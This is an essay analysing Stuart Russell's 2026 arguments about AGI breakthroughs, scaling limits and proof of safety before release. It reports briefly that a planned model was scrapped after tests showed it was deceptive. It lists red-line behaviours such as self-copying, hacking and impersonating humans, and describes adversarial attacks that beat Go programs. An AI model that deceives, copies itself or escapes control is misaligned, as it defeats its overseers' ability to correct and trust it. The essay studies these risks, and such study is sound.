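# Stuart Russell's February 2026 claims that AGI needs several breakthroughs and that AI should be shown safe before release

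## What Russell said in February 2026

Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard university textbook on artificial intelligence (AI). In February 2026, in the weeks around the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, he argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI) still needs major breakthroughs and that making present systems bigger will not supply them. By AGI he means AI at least equal to people in every dimension. "I've never really bought into this scaling argument," he said. He also said that "without safety you don't get the benefits", and argued that a company should have to show that an AI system is safe before releasing it, as the makers of airliners and nuclear reactors must.

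Both remarks come from a 52-minute podcast interview that the investor and policy adviser Anirudh Suri released on 5 February, eleven days before the summit opened. The interview is part of *AI Futures*, a series he produced with India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology. A business-news report, *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of $3 trillion AI bubble*, quotes both remarks.

### The exact wording

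The phrase "several major breakthroughs away" may not be Russell's own. Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell* (2026), a summary of the podcast dated 13 February, uses it in the headline and closing comments but not in any of the sentences it quotes from the conversation. In those sentences, Russell said that AI research is "stuck in a paradigm that is fundamentally impoverished" and that scale has only let people pretend otherwise. The business-news report gets the title of his textbook wrong, which casts doubt on its accuracy, but it and Stellar Moments give his remark about the race to AGI ("everyone loses") in the same words. The substance of what he said looks secure, though he may not have used the word "several".

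Russell had put the same case more carefully in January. Luisa Bomke (2026) interviewed him at the DLD conference in Munich for *It's time to get rid of the CEO*, which the German business daily Handelsblatt (2026) printed on 29 January. He said that the newest language models are closer to AGI than the older ones, but that they are "presumably" still not enough and that the field needs new ideas. When Bomke asked which ideas, he wouldn't say. Russell has said much more about what is wrong with present methods than about what would replace them.

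Russell stated the second claim most plainly in the Munich interview. Asked what rules he would impose on companies working towards AGI, he answered, in German, that they must prove that it is safe and that it benefits people. In an online session on 29 January, which Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026) summarises, he responded to the companies' complaint that they don't know how to meet any requirement on risk. He said that argument "wouldn't go down too well for nuclear power stations or for medicines".

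At the summit, Russell talked mostly about danger. On 17 February he told the news agency AFP that governments were letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth". The Indian broadcaster NDTV's report of the interview, *AI Arms Race Is 'Russian Roulette With Humanity,' Warns Top Researcher* (2026), includes nothing about the breakthroughs or proof of safety. He came closer to saying that AI should be shown safe before release at an event NDTV held in New Delhi. According to NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*, he urged governments to "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence". The title of another Indian appearance a few days later, Synapse's *Don't produce superintelligence until you know how to control it* (2026), summarized his position.

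### Who Russell is

Russell was born in Britain, studied at Oxford, earned his doctorate at Stanford and has taught at Berkeley since the 1980s. His textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, came out in the mid-1990s, and by Suri's count more than 1,400 universities in 128 countries use it. The first edition ended with a chapter called "What if we succeed?" Russell told Handelsblatt that the question did not worry him much at the time. He thought that dangerous systems were very far off, and that researchers would find ways to make them safe as the risks became clear. He changed his mind during a sabbatical in Paris from 2012 to 2014, because he began to see a possible path to AGI. In 2024 he gave a talk titled *AI: What If We Succeed?*

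Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016 and it works on what he calls "provably beneficial" systems (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*). He is also president of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, a volunteer body founded in 2024 that takes no corporate gifts. Its second annual conference, in Paris in 2026, drew more than 800 researchers from 65 countries, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm*.

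Russell rejects the label of sceptic. He told Handelsblatt that someone who makes sure that reactors don't explode is not a sceptic about nuclear energy. His earlier work is relevant to this comparison. SCAI's *Stuart RUSSELL* (2025) notes that he worked with the United Nations on a seismic monitoring system for the treaty that bans nuclear tests.

### Language models, scaling and AGI

Russell's first claim is mainly about large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions or even trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in text and calculates a probability for each word, or fragment of a word, that might come next. To write a reply, the system picks a likely word, adds it to the text and runs again. Russell often points out that the first language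 model dates from 1913, presumably meaning the mathematician Andrei Markov's study of letter sequences in Pushkin, and that nobody used to regard such models as a basis for intelligence.

Training sets the parameters. A program takes a passage from an enormous collection of text, runs the model on the opening words and looks up the probability *p* that the model gave to the word that came next. The error, or loss, is −ln *p*, which is about 0.1 when *p* is 0.9 and about 2.3 when *p* is 0.1. The program then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over trillions of words.

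Developers then train the model further by rewarding answers that people prefer and correct solutions to mathematical or programming problems that a computer can check. Training on checkable problems has produced reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Russell concedes that these newer systems are closer to AGI.

No one ever writes down the rules that the finished model follows. That is why Russell could say, in NDTV's *We Are Losing Control*, that these are "not systems that their creators understand". Both of his claims depend on this, because if nobody designed the mechanism, it is hard to say what it lacks or to guarantee what it will do.

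Scaling means improving such a system with more data, computing power and parameters while keeping the basic method the same. David Bader, who directs an institute for data science in New Jersey, says in *'We could hit a wall'* (2026) that trillions of dollars are going into scaling. Russell compares it to taking a steam generator the size of a living room and enlarging it until it is a gigawatt power station. His technical objection is that a neural network is a kind of circuit, which he considers inferior to a program.

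Russell defines AGI strictly, as AI "at least equal to humans in every dimension." This excludes a system that outperforms every living mathematician but needs thousands of examples to learn something a child learns from five. Other people use the term for AI that can do most paid work, or most desk work. They could say AGI had arrived while Russell said it had not, without either being wrong about the facts.

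### The control problem

The control problem is the question of how people can permanently keep power over entities more powerful than themselves. Russell traces it to a 1951 lecture in which Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, said that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that we should expect them to take control. Russell usually compares our position to that of chimpanzees, who have no say in whether their species survives, because humans decide.

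Russell thinks that trying to give the machine the right goals fails. His example is King Midas, who asked that everything he touched should turn to gold, and whose food then turned to gold too. In what Russell calls the standard model of AI, a person sets an objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. That was harmless when the machine was a laboratory robot fetching a visitor from the lift, but a powerful system operating in the wider world will find ways of meeting the objective that nobody thought to forbid. According to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026, in Ukrainian), he said in October that he regrets introducing the term "alignment" in this sense in 2014. People take it to mean building machines that know precisely what we want, which he considers unattainable.

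He would rather have machines that remain unsure what people want, learn it from how people behave, and accept correction because they might be wrong. Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026) reports that he was still making this proposal in November. He told Handelsblatt that his group has initial answers and a theoretical framework. This seems slightly at odds with his statement on the podcast that "we don't know how to control systems that are more intelligent than human beings". He probably means that his theory applies to machines built differently, and that no one has a method for controlling the ones companies are building.

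### Why the two claims belong together

Russell considers regulation urgent even though AGI needs discoveries that nobody has made, because nobody can predict when those discoveries will come. He told Handelsblatt that his gut feeling was about a 25 per cent chance that the breakthroughs will arrive before investors lose patience, and a 75 per cent chance that the AI bubble will burst first. He expects present technology to fail to earn back what companies are spending on it, which he puts at around $3 trillion.

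Russell's 25 per cent is a guess about a race between research and the financial markets, not about whether AGI is possible. In the December 2025 interview *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, he expects AGI eventually even if the bubble bursts, and hopes that a crash would give us a decade to redirect the technology.

Jason Pohl, of Berkeley's news office, asked Russell for a hundred words on what to watch in 2026, and Russell's answer connected the two claims. He said a burst bubble would do severe economic damage. Avoiding one would take breakthroughs that bring AGI close, which he considered the worse outcome because developers have "no cogent proposal for how to control such systems".

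In January 2020, *Controlling AI* (Russell and Chen, 2020) included natural language understanding among the conceptual breakthroughs that AGI still required. ChatGPT appeared less than three years later. Whether such systems really understand language is debatable, but hardly anyone would now list it as a breakthrough still to come. This supports Russell's case for preparing early, because it shows how quickly a missing breakthrough can arrive. It fits less well with his view of scaling, since much of the advance came from enlarging a design published in 2017.

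Russell's demand for proof of safety doesn't depend on AGI. He wants companies to rule out certain behaviours in advance, including impersonating a human being and advising terrorists on biological weapons, and a system far short of AGI could do either. Someone who thinks AGI needs more or fewer breakthroughs than he says still has to assess this demand separately.

### Three things "proof" can mean

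Russell says that companies must prove their systems safe. This could mean providing a mathematical proof, statistical evidence from tests, or a reasoned case that satisfies a regulator, and he has used examples of each.

A mathematical proof can show that a system meets a specification, a precise statement of what it must and must not do. If the proof is correct and its assumptions hold, it covers every case, including those nobody tried. Russell has such proofs in mind when he talks of guarantees, and when he proposes computer chips that would run a program only if it passed a check of its safety properties. He told Handelsblatt that the specification is fairly easy to write for an aircraft, which shouldn't touch the ground unless you want it to, but admitted that it is hard even to define "safe" for a system as general as a chatbot.

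Tests give statistical evidence. Russell's example is an aircraft engine that has to run for 80,000 hours without failing. That is more than nine years, so it can hardly describe a trial of one engine before certification, but it illustrates the arithmetic. If failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of no failure in *T* hours is e^(−λ*T*), which is about 5 per cent when λ is 3/*T*. So after 80,000 hours without a failure, an engineer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the engine fails less than about once in 27,000 hours.

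For human extinction, Russell suggests a standard of perhaps a one in 100 million chance per year. By the same calculation, showing through trials alone that a system meets this standard would take some 300 million years of running without failure. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use, but some users deliberately look for inputs that make AI systems fail.

Tests can still give a company good reason not to release a model. In October 2026 OpenAI scrapped the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed it was deceptive. "I think it's about time," Russell said in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*.

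A reasoned case, which engineers call a safety case, argues that a system is safe enough for a stated purpose. It draws on whatever the developer has, such as proofs about some parts, test results, limits on use, and plans for when things go wrong. An official then accepts it or sends it back, much as an inspector decides whether a new building may open, which is another of Russell's comparisons. Whether safety has been "proved" in this sense depends partly on who needs convincing. Russell told Handelsblatt that the argument for AGI would have to persuade the scientific community and win broad public acceptance.

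## Why Russell thinks larger models will not reach AGI

Russell's technical objection to scaling is based on the difference between a circuit and a program. A circuit is a fixed network of elements, and a signal passes through each element once to produce an answer. A program is a list of instructions that can repeat steps and store results, so it can keep working for as long as the input requires. Stellar Moments reports that on the February podcast Russell said the field has done almost nothing since 2012 except train circuits, and that programs are "massively more expressive and capable than circuits".

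In 2012 a neural network won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and much of the field changed its approach. Until then, as Russell (2023) told the US Senate in written testimony, AI researchers had mostly broken intelligence into parts and tried to understand and build each one. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, skips most of that work. Russell told Ford in *Architects of Intelligence* that a circuit whose connection strengths fit the training examples will, "if you're lucky", also classify new images correctly.

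Russell argues that many procedures can be written as short programs but require large circuits, so a circuit has more to learn and needs more data to learn it. What it learns often holds only for cases like those in the data. In his view, scaling makes failures rarer by supplying more cases, but it doesn't remove their cause.

### Counting ones

A three-line program can tell whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. It starts with the answer "even", reads each bit in turn, and switches the answer whenever the bit is 1. The same program works for strings of any length.

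You can build a circuit for the job out of XOR gates, which have two inputs and output 1 when exactly one of them is 1. For 1,000 bits you need 999 gates. No circuit of two-input gates can use fewer, because each gate merges two signals into one and the circuit has to reduce 1,000 signals to one. If the string has 1,001 bits, the circuit has no input for the last bit.

999 gates is not many, since a phone contains billions of transistors. But the circuit contains the rule 999 times, while the program contains it once, and a learner has to get every copy right. A circuit limited to two layers, with AND gates feeding a single OR gate, needs far more gates. It must have a separate AND gate for every string with an odd number of ones, which comes to 2^999, or about 5 × 10^300.

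Real neural networks do better than this because each element can add up many inputs at once. They can solve the 1,000-bit problem with a thousand elements, each of which switches on when the number of ones reaches a different threshold, and one more element to combine the outputs. A neural network can therefore count ones, and the example shows only that a circuit of fixed size needs separate elements for steps that a program repeats.

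Russell's work on the nuclear test-ban treaty is a less artificial example. *The Future of AI*, the slides for a 2021 Berkeley lecture, sets out the core of his seismic monitoring system in 14 statements. Some give the probable number of seismic events and the likely place, depth and strength of each. Others give the chance that a station detects an event and the signal it would record. The system works backwards from the signals of 150 stations to the events that probably caused them. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, says the first version took only a few minutes to write, although it may create hundreds of thousands of variables when it runs. But the people who wrote it already knew the physics, whereas a machine with general intelligence would have to come up with such programs itself.

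### Why larger circuits need more data

A standard result in learning theory makes the link between length and data fairly precise. Suppose a learner chooses among rules that take at most *b* bits to write down, and finds one that fits all its training examples. Then about (0.69*b* + 3)/ε examples are enough to be 95 per cent sure that the rule is wrong on less than a fraction ε of new cases. If the three-line program takes 60 characters, or 480 bits, about 34,000 examples are enough to be equally sure that its error is below 1 per cent. For a circuit with a million parameters of 16 bits each, the formula gives 1.1 billion examples.

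The formula gives a number of examples that is enough, but real networks often need far fewer. Some have more parameters than training examples and still do well on new data, which this kind of counting can't explain. So I would not rely on the exact figures, but it is still true that, other things being equal, a shorter rule takes less evidence to identify.

Multiplication shows how scaling can hide a model's failure to learn a rule. In *The Trouble with AI*, Harris (2023) discussed the limits of deep learning with Russell and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. According to Summify's *The Trouble with AI*, a machine-made summary of the conversation, one example was a model that failed at four-digit multiplication despite many training examples. There are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, and adding a digit to both numbers multiplies the number of pairs by 100. A model that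 only memorised answers would therefore need 100 times the data to handle one more digit. It would improve with each increase in data without ever learning to multiply.

Russell sees the same pattern in the industry's habit of using a hundred times more data when a model doesn't learn well from what it has, although no one thinks that large language models only memorise. He says that people first claimed larger language models would be enough, then turned to reasoning models when the returns diminished and used the extra computing power to explore more lines of reasoning. He responded to both ideas with "No, that's not correct."

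### What a transformer can compute

Nearly all large language models use a design called the transformer, and theorists have learned a good deal about its limits. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal (2023) studied a transformer with a fixed number of layers that answers immediately after reading its input. For every position in the text, each layer computes a weighted sum of information from other positions and then transforms it. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that threshold gates, which switch on when enough of their inputs are on, can do the same computation in a fixed number of layers however long the text is. Their proof assumes that the precision of the model's numbers grows only with the logarithm of the text's length.

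Such a circuit can count ones, but it probably can't solve some other problems that look easy. One example is tracking a ball under one of five cups through a long list of swaps, such as first cup with third, then second with fifth. A short loop of code can do this. But if fixed-depth threshold circuits are as limited as most theorists believe, no transformer that answers immediately can solve the puzzle for lists of every length.

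This result gives Russell only limited support because it concerns lists of every length. A circuit can combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, doubling the length of list it can handle with each round. Forty rounds would cover a trillion swaps, so a model with enough layers could in principle handle any list anyone is likely to give it.

The limit also changes once the model writes out intermediate steps, because it then runs each time with its own notes in front of it. In the cup puzzle it can write down where the ball is after each swap, and every step then depends only on the last position and the next swap. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that if the number of steps grows in proportion to the input, a transformer can solve every problem of this kind, where a fixed amount of memory is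 enough. If the number of steps may grow as any polynomial in the length of the input, it can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. (Both results assume slightly modified versions of the standard design.)

Russell's distinction doesn't fit a reasoning model very well. The network is a circuit, but the whole system runs that circuit in a loop with a memory, which makes it a program by his definition. He came close to granting this in Munich, where he described reasoning models as language models combined with classical algorithms that search systematically through possible steps of thought. Today's models can also write the three-line program for counting ones and run it. The most successful known way to produce programs automatically is to ask a large language model, which is a difficulty for the view that training circuits leads away from programs.

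### Being able to express a procedure and being able to learn it

Merrill and Sabharwal's theorems concern what some setting of the parameters could do. They don't show that training will find that setting, and the stronger part of Russell's case is about whether it will.

Counting ones shows the difficulty. Training improves a network by small adjustments, each of which should lower the error a little. Suppose a network has learned to take 999 of the 1,000 bits into account correctly but ignores the last one. On random strings the last bit is 1 half the time, so the network is right only half the time. Its error is the same as random guessing would give, even though it is close to the right solution, so the error can't guide the adjustments.

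Intermediate steps help here as well. If the training examples include the running answer after each bit, the network only has to learn four cases, one for each combination of the previous answer and the next bit. Noam Wies, Yoav Levine and Amnon Shashua proved a similar result in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (2023) for the harder version in which the learner isn't told which bits count. They showed that networks can learn this version efficiently only if the training data includes intermediate steps.

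The steps have to come from somewhere. Textbooks give the steps for long multiplication. For problems with answers a computer can check, a model can try many sequences of steps, and training can reward those that reach the right answer. It is less clear where the steps would come from when nobody knows the method or can quickly check the answer. I think this is the most defensible version of Russell's objection, although he didn't put it this way on the podcast.

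Researchers also have a good reason to train circuits. Programs may be easier to express things in, but they are much harder to search. Researchers can change a connection strength in a circuit by a tiny amount and see whether the result gets slightly better, whereas changing one character of a program will usually make it crash.

Russell has given deep learning credit for this. In *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020), a Future of Life Institute podcast with the psychologist Steven Pinker, he said most people would not have expected that anyone could train a network of 1,000 layers with 20,000 units in each. He called deep learning a wonderful set of advances, but no more the whole of AI than group theory is the whole of mathematics. He expected progress to continue without major new concepts for about another decade, which would be until around 2030, and then to hit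 a wall unless the field brought back its older ideas.

By 2022 he was predicting that over the coming decade AI would move back towards systems built on logic and probability, with deep learning connecting them to raw data such as images. He admitted that this view was "far from universally shared". So far this shift hasn't happened. The leading systems still have a large trained network at their centre, though they now use ordinary programs as tools.

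### How many examples people and machines need

Russell's other main argument is that machines need far too many examples to learn. On the February podcast he said that what a person learns from four or five examples might take a present-day system four or five billion. He has been making this comparison for years. He told Pinker about a psychology class at Stanford in the mid-1980s, where someone asked Gordon Bower how many examples people needed to learn the kind of thing machine-learning researchers were working on. Bower answered, "One. Sometimes two, usually one." Russell's own example is a child who sees one crude drawing of a giraffe in a picture book and can then recognise giraffes for life.

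The child can do this, he argued, because of what she already knows. She can tell the animal from the background, and she knows that animals come in kinds and that an animal's shape is relevant to its kind but its owner isn't. Nobody can learn reliably from one example without a lot of such knowledge. A network that starts without it has to learn from the data which features matter, and may rely on the background because the photographs of one animal all have similar scenery.

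But this comparison counts all of the machine's training and only the last step of the child's. By the time she sees the giraffe, the child has spent several years looking at things, with a brain that evolution had suited to the task. A language model that has finished its training is in a somewhat similar position. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) showed that GPT-3, an ancestor of the models behind ChatGPT, could pick up many new tasks from a few examples in its input, with no change to its parameters. Russell partly anticipated this objection. He told Pinker that deep-learning researchers would say a network builds up internal features that make the next concept easier to learn, and that "there's probably some truth in that too".

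Another of his remarks from 2020 has not held up well. He mocked the idea that a machine could learn from billions or trillions of examples to do something as complicated as writing an email to ask for a job, and said that the universe doesn't contain enough data to learn behaviour by mapping everything one has ever perceived directly onto what to do next. He may be right about the amount of data in the universe, but developers have trained models on trillions of words, and those models write good job applications.

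A real difference remains in how much data people and machines need to acquire prior knowledge. Russell wrote in 2022 that language systems processed thousands of times more text in a few days than any human has ever read, and that their understanding was still brittle. Whether this difference matters depends on the task. Text is plentiful, and a computer can generate unlimited games of Go or algebra exercises. Pinker gave curing cancer as an example of a task without enough data, since nobody has 60 million other diseases and their cures for a machine to learn from. A trained model may not need that many examples if it can apply what it learned elsewhere. Otherwise, more computing power won't produce the missing examples.

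### The Go experiments

Go is a board game in which players capture stones by surrounding them. By 2017 computers were beating the best human players. In 2020 Russell described DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo as part circuit, a network that judges how promising a position is, and part search, a conventional program that looks ahead through possible moves. He said the network perhaps judges positions better than any person can at a glance. People instead think about whether a group of stones will survive, or about trading one territory for another, he said, and they reason backwards from what they want.

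Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), found that a design of this kind had a serious weakness. They trained a program solely to beat a fixed version of KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The new program could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though amateurs could beat the new program.

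It won by letting KataGo form a ring of stones and then gradually surrounding the ring, which KataGo kept rating as safe until it could no longer be saved. The trick also worked against other leading programs. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player who co-wrote the paper, learned it and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without computer help during play.

The likely explanation fits Russell's argument closely. A group of stones survives as long as it has "liberties", which are empty points next to it. A program can count the liberties of a group of any shape with a simple loop that visits each stone, marks it, and counts each empty neighbour once. KataGo's network had to learn from games how to judge liberties. One hypothesis is that it passes partial counts from stone to stone, so when the stones form a ring, the counts go round it and include the same liberties more than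 once. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* adds that training games probably do little to determine how a network treats a count that is much too large. Such counts are rare, and whether a group with many liberties is safe depends on what surrounds it.

Giving KataGo more time to look ahead made it harder to beat but didn't remove the weakness, since the search still relies on the network's evaluation of positions. Retraining didn't remove it either. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tom Tseng and colleagues (2024) tried three repairs: training KataGo on positions that contained the trick, alternating many rounds of attack and defence, and replacing the network with one of a different design, a vision transformer. The repairs stopped some of the old attacks, but newly trained attackers beat the three defended programs in 91, 81 and 78 per cent of games, mostly with new versions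 of the ring.

Russell brought up the defeats in the conversation with Harris in March 2023, and Summify lists them among the things that had made him more concerned about AI's limitations. They are good evidence that a network can be far better than people on average without having learned a rule that any beginner knows, especially since Go has exact rules and the program can play itself as often as its developers like. They don't show that such gaps will keep AI from reaching AGI. Nobody has written the liberty-counting loop into the network, but a system that could detect that it kept losing and write that loop itself could fix the problem.

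### The abilities Russell says are missing

The circuit argument is about what is wrong with present methods. Russell has also listed what AGI would have to be able to do. In *Human Compatible* (2019), his book on the control problem, he named four areas where conceptual breakthroughs were still to come:

- understanding language, together with common sense
- learning concepts and theories cumulatively, so that each discovery helps with the next
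- discovering useful high-level actions to plan with
- managing its own mental activity, that is, deciding what is worth thinking about

The third concerns the high-level actions that make long-term planning possible. A 12-year-old who wants to understand the laws of physics can't plan every muscle movement for the next 15 years, but she can plan to do a PhD, which breaks down into taking courses, which break down into reading books. Russell told Pinker that we get thousands of these ready-made actions from our language, and that AI researchers didn't really understand how a machine could build up its own stock. Managing mental activity matters because no one has time to think everything through. People switch between kinds of thinking as the situation requires, and Russell thought AI was very far from doing the same.

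His later lists are similar. The 2021 slides list real understanding of language, the integration of learning with knowledge, "long-range thinking at multiple levels of abstraction", and the cumulative discovery of concepts and theories. The 2022 essay lists language understanding, decisions over long timescales and the cumulative use of knowledge in learning. By 2023, after ChatGPT's release, he was more tentative. He told the World Economic Forum that language models seemed to lack a consistent internal model of the world and probably had difficulty with long-term planning, but that many people were trying to fix the planning problem "right now". He called the language model a piece of the puzzle whose shape nobody quite knew. In a 2024 talk, Russell said that many basic concepts were still missing, but reported that Peter Norvig, his textbook co-author, believes the field already has the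 basic template.

None of the later lists includes a test for whether a machine has a given ability, so it is hard to tell when a machine has achieved it. For example, a model that works on a software project for a day is doing some kind of long-range thinking, but Russell could reasonably reply that it isn't the kind he meant.

Russell refused to name the new ideas in Munich and gave no reason, but he thinks that AGI without a means of control could end in extinction, so he has an obvious motive for keeping quiet about how to build it. His published work suggests where he would look. The 2021 slides quote the AI researcher François Chollet, who saw promise in "models closer to general-purpose computer programs", and then turn directly to probabilistic programming, the technique behind the seismic system. But this is a guess, and nobody else can assess Russell's argument while the ideas it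 rests on are undisclosed.

### The 25 per cent forecast

Russell therefore puts the chance of breakthroughs in time at 25 per cent and the chance that the bubble bursts at 75 per cent. If present methods can't deliver what the companies have promised, the companies need new ideas before their investors give up.

Russell's $3 trillion estimate covers investment from 2026 to 2028, and he has compared its scale to 50 Manhattan Projects. To earn even 10 per cent a year on $3 trillion, the industry would need annual profits of $300 billion, or more if the chips need replacing every few years. "We're nowhere close to generating that," he said of the return investors would need, according to *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of $3 trillion AI bubble*.

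He expects any collapse to be quick. "They just all run for the exits as fast as they can," he told the Financial Times, according to The Decoder's *Warnings about runaway expectations are growing louder throughout the AI industry*. He was thinking of the 1980s, when companies invested heavily in an earlier kind of AI, found too few profitable uses, and pulled out. Funding then stayed low for years.

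The two percentages add up to 100, so they exclude the possibility that present methods keep improving gradually and earn enough to satisfy investors without any breakthrough. This is roughly what the leading companies are betting on. Russell evidently considers it too unlikely to count, but the circuit argument doesn't establish that, because a system can fall well short of AGI and still be worth a great deal of money. A crash wouldn't prove him right about the technology either, since investors in the dot-com boom lost fortunes on the internet even though it worked.

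More money may not improve the odds of a breakthrough much. Russell said on the podcast that he is most surprised that nearly everyone is pursuing the same strategy with trillions of dollars at stake. He thinks investors like scaling because the technology industry already knows how to do it. In his 2022 essay, he quoted what John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, said in 1977 when asked what the field needed: "What you want is 1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project." McCarthy wanted the Einsteins first, and he thought it would take between five and 500 years.

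## Why Russell wants safety shown before release

Russell supports his case for regulating before the breakthroughs arrive with a story from nuclear physics. In September 1933 Lord Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The next morning Leo Szilard read about the speech in the newspaper, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell told this story in his written testimony of July 2023, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, and concluded that it is better to prepare too early than too late. The first reactor ran nine years after Szilard's walk, so such an idea can leave some time to react, but not much.

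Russell wants to prepare by requiring AI providers to show that their products meet set safety criteria before selling them, as the makers of reactors, medicines and (his example) sandwiches already must. "If that's not possible, so be it," he wrote.

### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof matters more for AI than for most products because nobody can predict with much confidence what a large model will do. If a regulator has to show that a model is dangerous before stopping its release, and neither the regulator nor the company understands the model, the regulator will usually fail and the model will go on sale. If the company has to show that the model is safe instead, the same lack of understanding will keep the model off the market.

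In the January 2026 webinar that Stellar Moments summarises, Russell imagined an aviation industry that breeds enormous birds to carry passengers instead of building aircraft. The regulator asks for safety standards, and the companies reply that they can't guarantee anything because they don't know how the birds work. The birds keep eating the passengers or dropping them in the ocean. "That's the situation that we're in," he said. A regulator would tell the companies to build something else, not excuse the birds from safety standards because they are hard to understand.

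He accepts that this might happen to AI. He said that training "a giant black box with 10 trillion parameters" may turn out not to be feasible, because such a system can't support the guarantees people require. His rule could therefore keep every current large language model off the market. The comparison with airliners makes the proposal sound milder, since most new airliners are eventually certified.

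Russell told Handelsblatt that an open letter he had signed only asked for AGI to wait until it was clear how to make it safe. He doesn't call this a ban, but the newspaper interview *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* describes what is presumably the same letter, which had 800 signatories, as calling for a ban on superintelligent AI until people can build it safely. There is no practical difference between the two descriptions as long as nobody knows how to make such AI safe.

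### Safety as a condition of the benefits

Russell argues that an unsafe technology doesn't deliver its benefits for long. He gives two historical examples in reply to opponents of regulation, who often assume that safety requires slower progress.

One example is the Boeing 737 Max 8, two of which crashed, killing 346 people. Russell puts the total cost at about $80 billion and says that the United States lost its lead in commercial aviation to Airbus "because of deregulation". According to Stellar Moments, he said that Boeing had bypassed certification. The American regulator did certify the aircraft, but it had left much of the checking to Boeing. The example still supports strict approval, but it also shows that an approval system can fail when the regulator depends on the company for information, and AI regulators would get nearly all of their information from companies.

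The other is domestic electricity, which caused frequent fires and electrocutions in its early years. Insurers jointly created Underwriters Laboratories to certify equipment, and Russell argues that electricity would have spread much less easily without it. This supports his point about benefits well, but it is weaker support for approval before release, because people already had electricity at home when the insurers created the lab, and the lab was a private body, not a government licensing office.

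Neither example shows that waiting is free, and Russell's own figures suggest that it would be very expensive. He told the Senate that AGI could raise world output about tenfold, which he valued at $14 quadrillion in today's money. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, a year's delay would cost about 5 per cent of that, or $700 trillion, several times the world's annual output. On money alone, a one-year delay would be worthwhile only if it cut the chance of losing everything by about five percentage points. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent might well expect a year of safety research to do that, but someone who puts it at 1 per cent could not. This calculation leaves out the value of everybody's life, and including it would make the case for waiting much stronger.

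Russell can also reply that much of the benefit doesn't need AGI. He told Handelsblatt that perhaps the most important AI result of recent years was the protein-folding work that won a 2024 Nobel Prize. Those models are specialised tools with little connection to AGI or large language models. If narrow systems can supply a good part of the medicine and science that people hope for, then the figure of $700 trillion a year overstates the cost of holding back general ones.

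### How the proposal developed

In July 2023 Russell asked the Senate for licensing of AI providers and registration of hardware, software and possibly large training runs. He also wanted a new federal agency, because the field changes too fast for Congress to keep rewriting the law. He argued that licences needn't be a heavy burden, since an American restaurant needs about ten permits to open and about 50,000 new restaurants open every year.

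Russell acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to write a criterion for such a law that would exclude only the systems that threaten human existence. He also said that AI companies had no accepted safe design to follow, whereas companies building nuclear reactors do. Extending the comparison, he wrote that existing methods of making language models behave "leak radioactivity continuously and explode frequently".

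Russell proposed red lines to address this problem. Fortune (2023) reported in September that his proposed regulations would essentially be a series of red lines set by governments around the world. In December he gave a Senate forum the *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), which focuses on the principle that developers must rigorously demonstrate to regulators that a system is safe before they release it. He conceded that "safe" was "too general and ill-defined a requirement", and asked for proof, at a minimum, that a system would not do certain obviously unacceptable things.

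By January 2026, Russell was attaching numbers to his demand. Koch reports in *Germansplaining* that he told the Munich conference a developer should have to show before deployment that the risk of losing control is below a strictly defined threshold. In the webinar the same month, he insisted on approval in advance rather than fines after the harm. In June he called for licensing again, this time in a Guardian article. His basic demand has hardly changed since 2023, and the main addition is the risk threshold.

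### Red lines

A red line is a behaviour that an AI system must never show. Because "safe" is hard to define for a chatbot, Russell wants the law to name some acts that nearly everyone rejects and require evidence that the system won't commit them. In 2023 his examples were copying itself, breaking into other computers, revealing classified information and defaming real people. The examples he gave Handelsblatt were copying itself without human permission, posing as a human and advising terrorists on biological weapons.

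He calls these common-sense no-gos. That seems right as a list of things people don't want, but some are much easier to test for than others. An inspector can define self-copying fairly exactly as a model's parameters ending up running on a machine where nobody authorised them. Defamation is harder to test for because it depends on whether a statement is true, and a model may have no means of finding out. A company can't easily show that its model will never reveal classified information, because it doesn't have a list of the secrets. The same explanation of how to grow a virus could help a vaccine researcher or a terrorist.

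Russell also relaxed "never" in the webinar, saying that different harms call for different tolerances and suggesting that a system might be allowed to impersonate a human once a month. That limit would still be strict if it applied to a chatbot that holds a billion conversations a day, since it would allow one failure in about 30 billion conversations. In his 2023 testimony he noted that training with human feedback makes dangerous answers rarer but does not eliminate them, so the models of that time would have failed even this looser standard.

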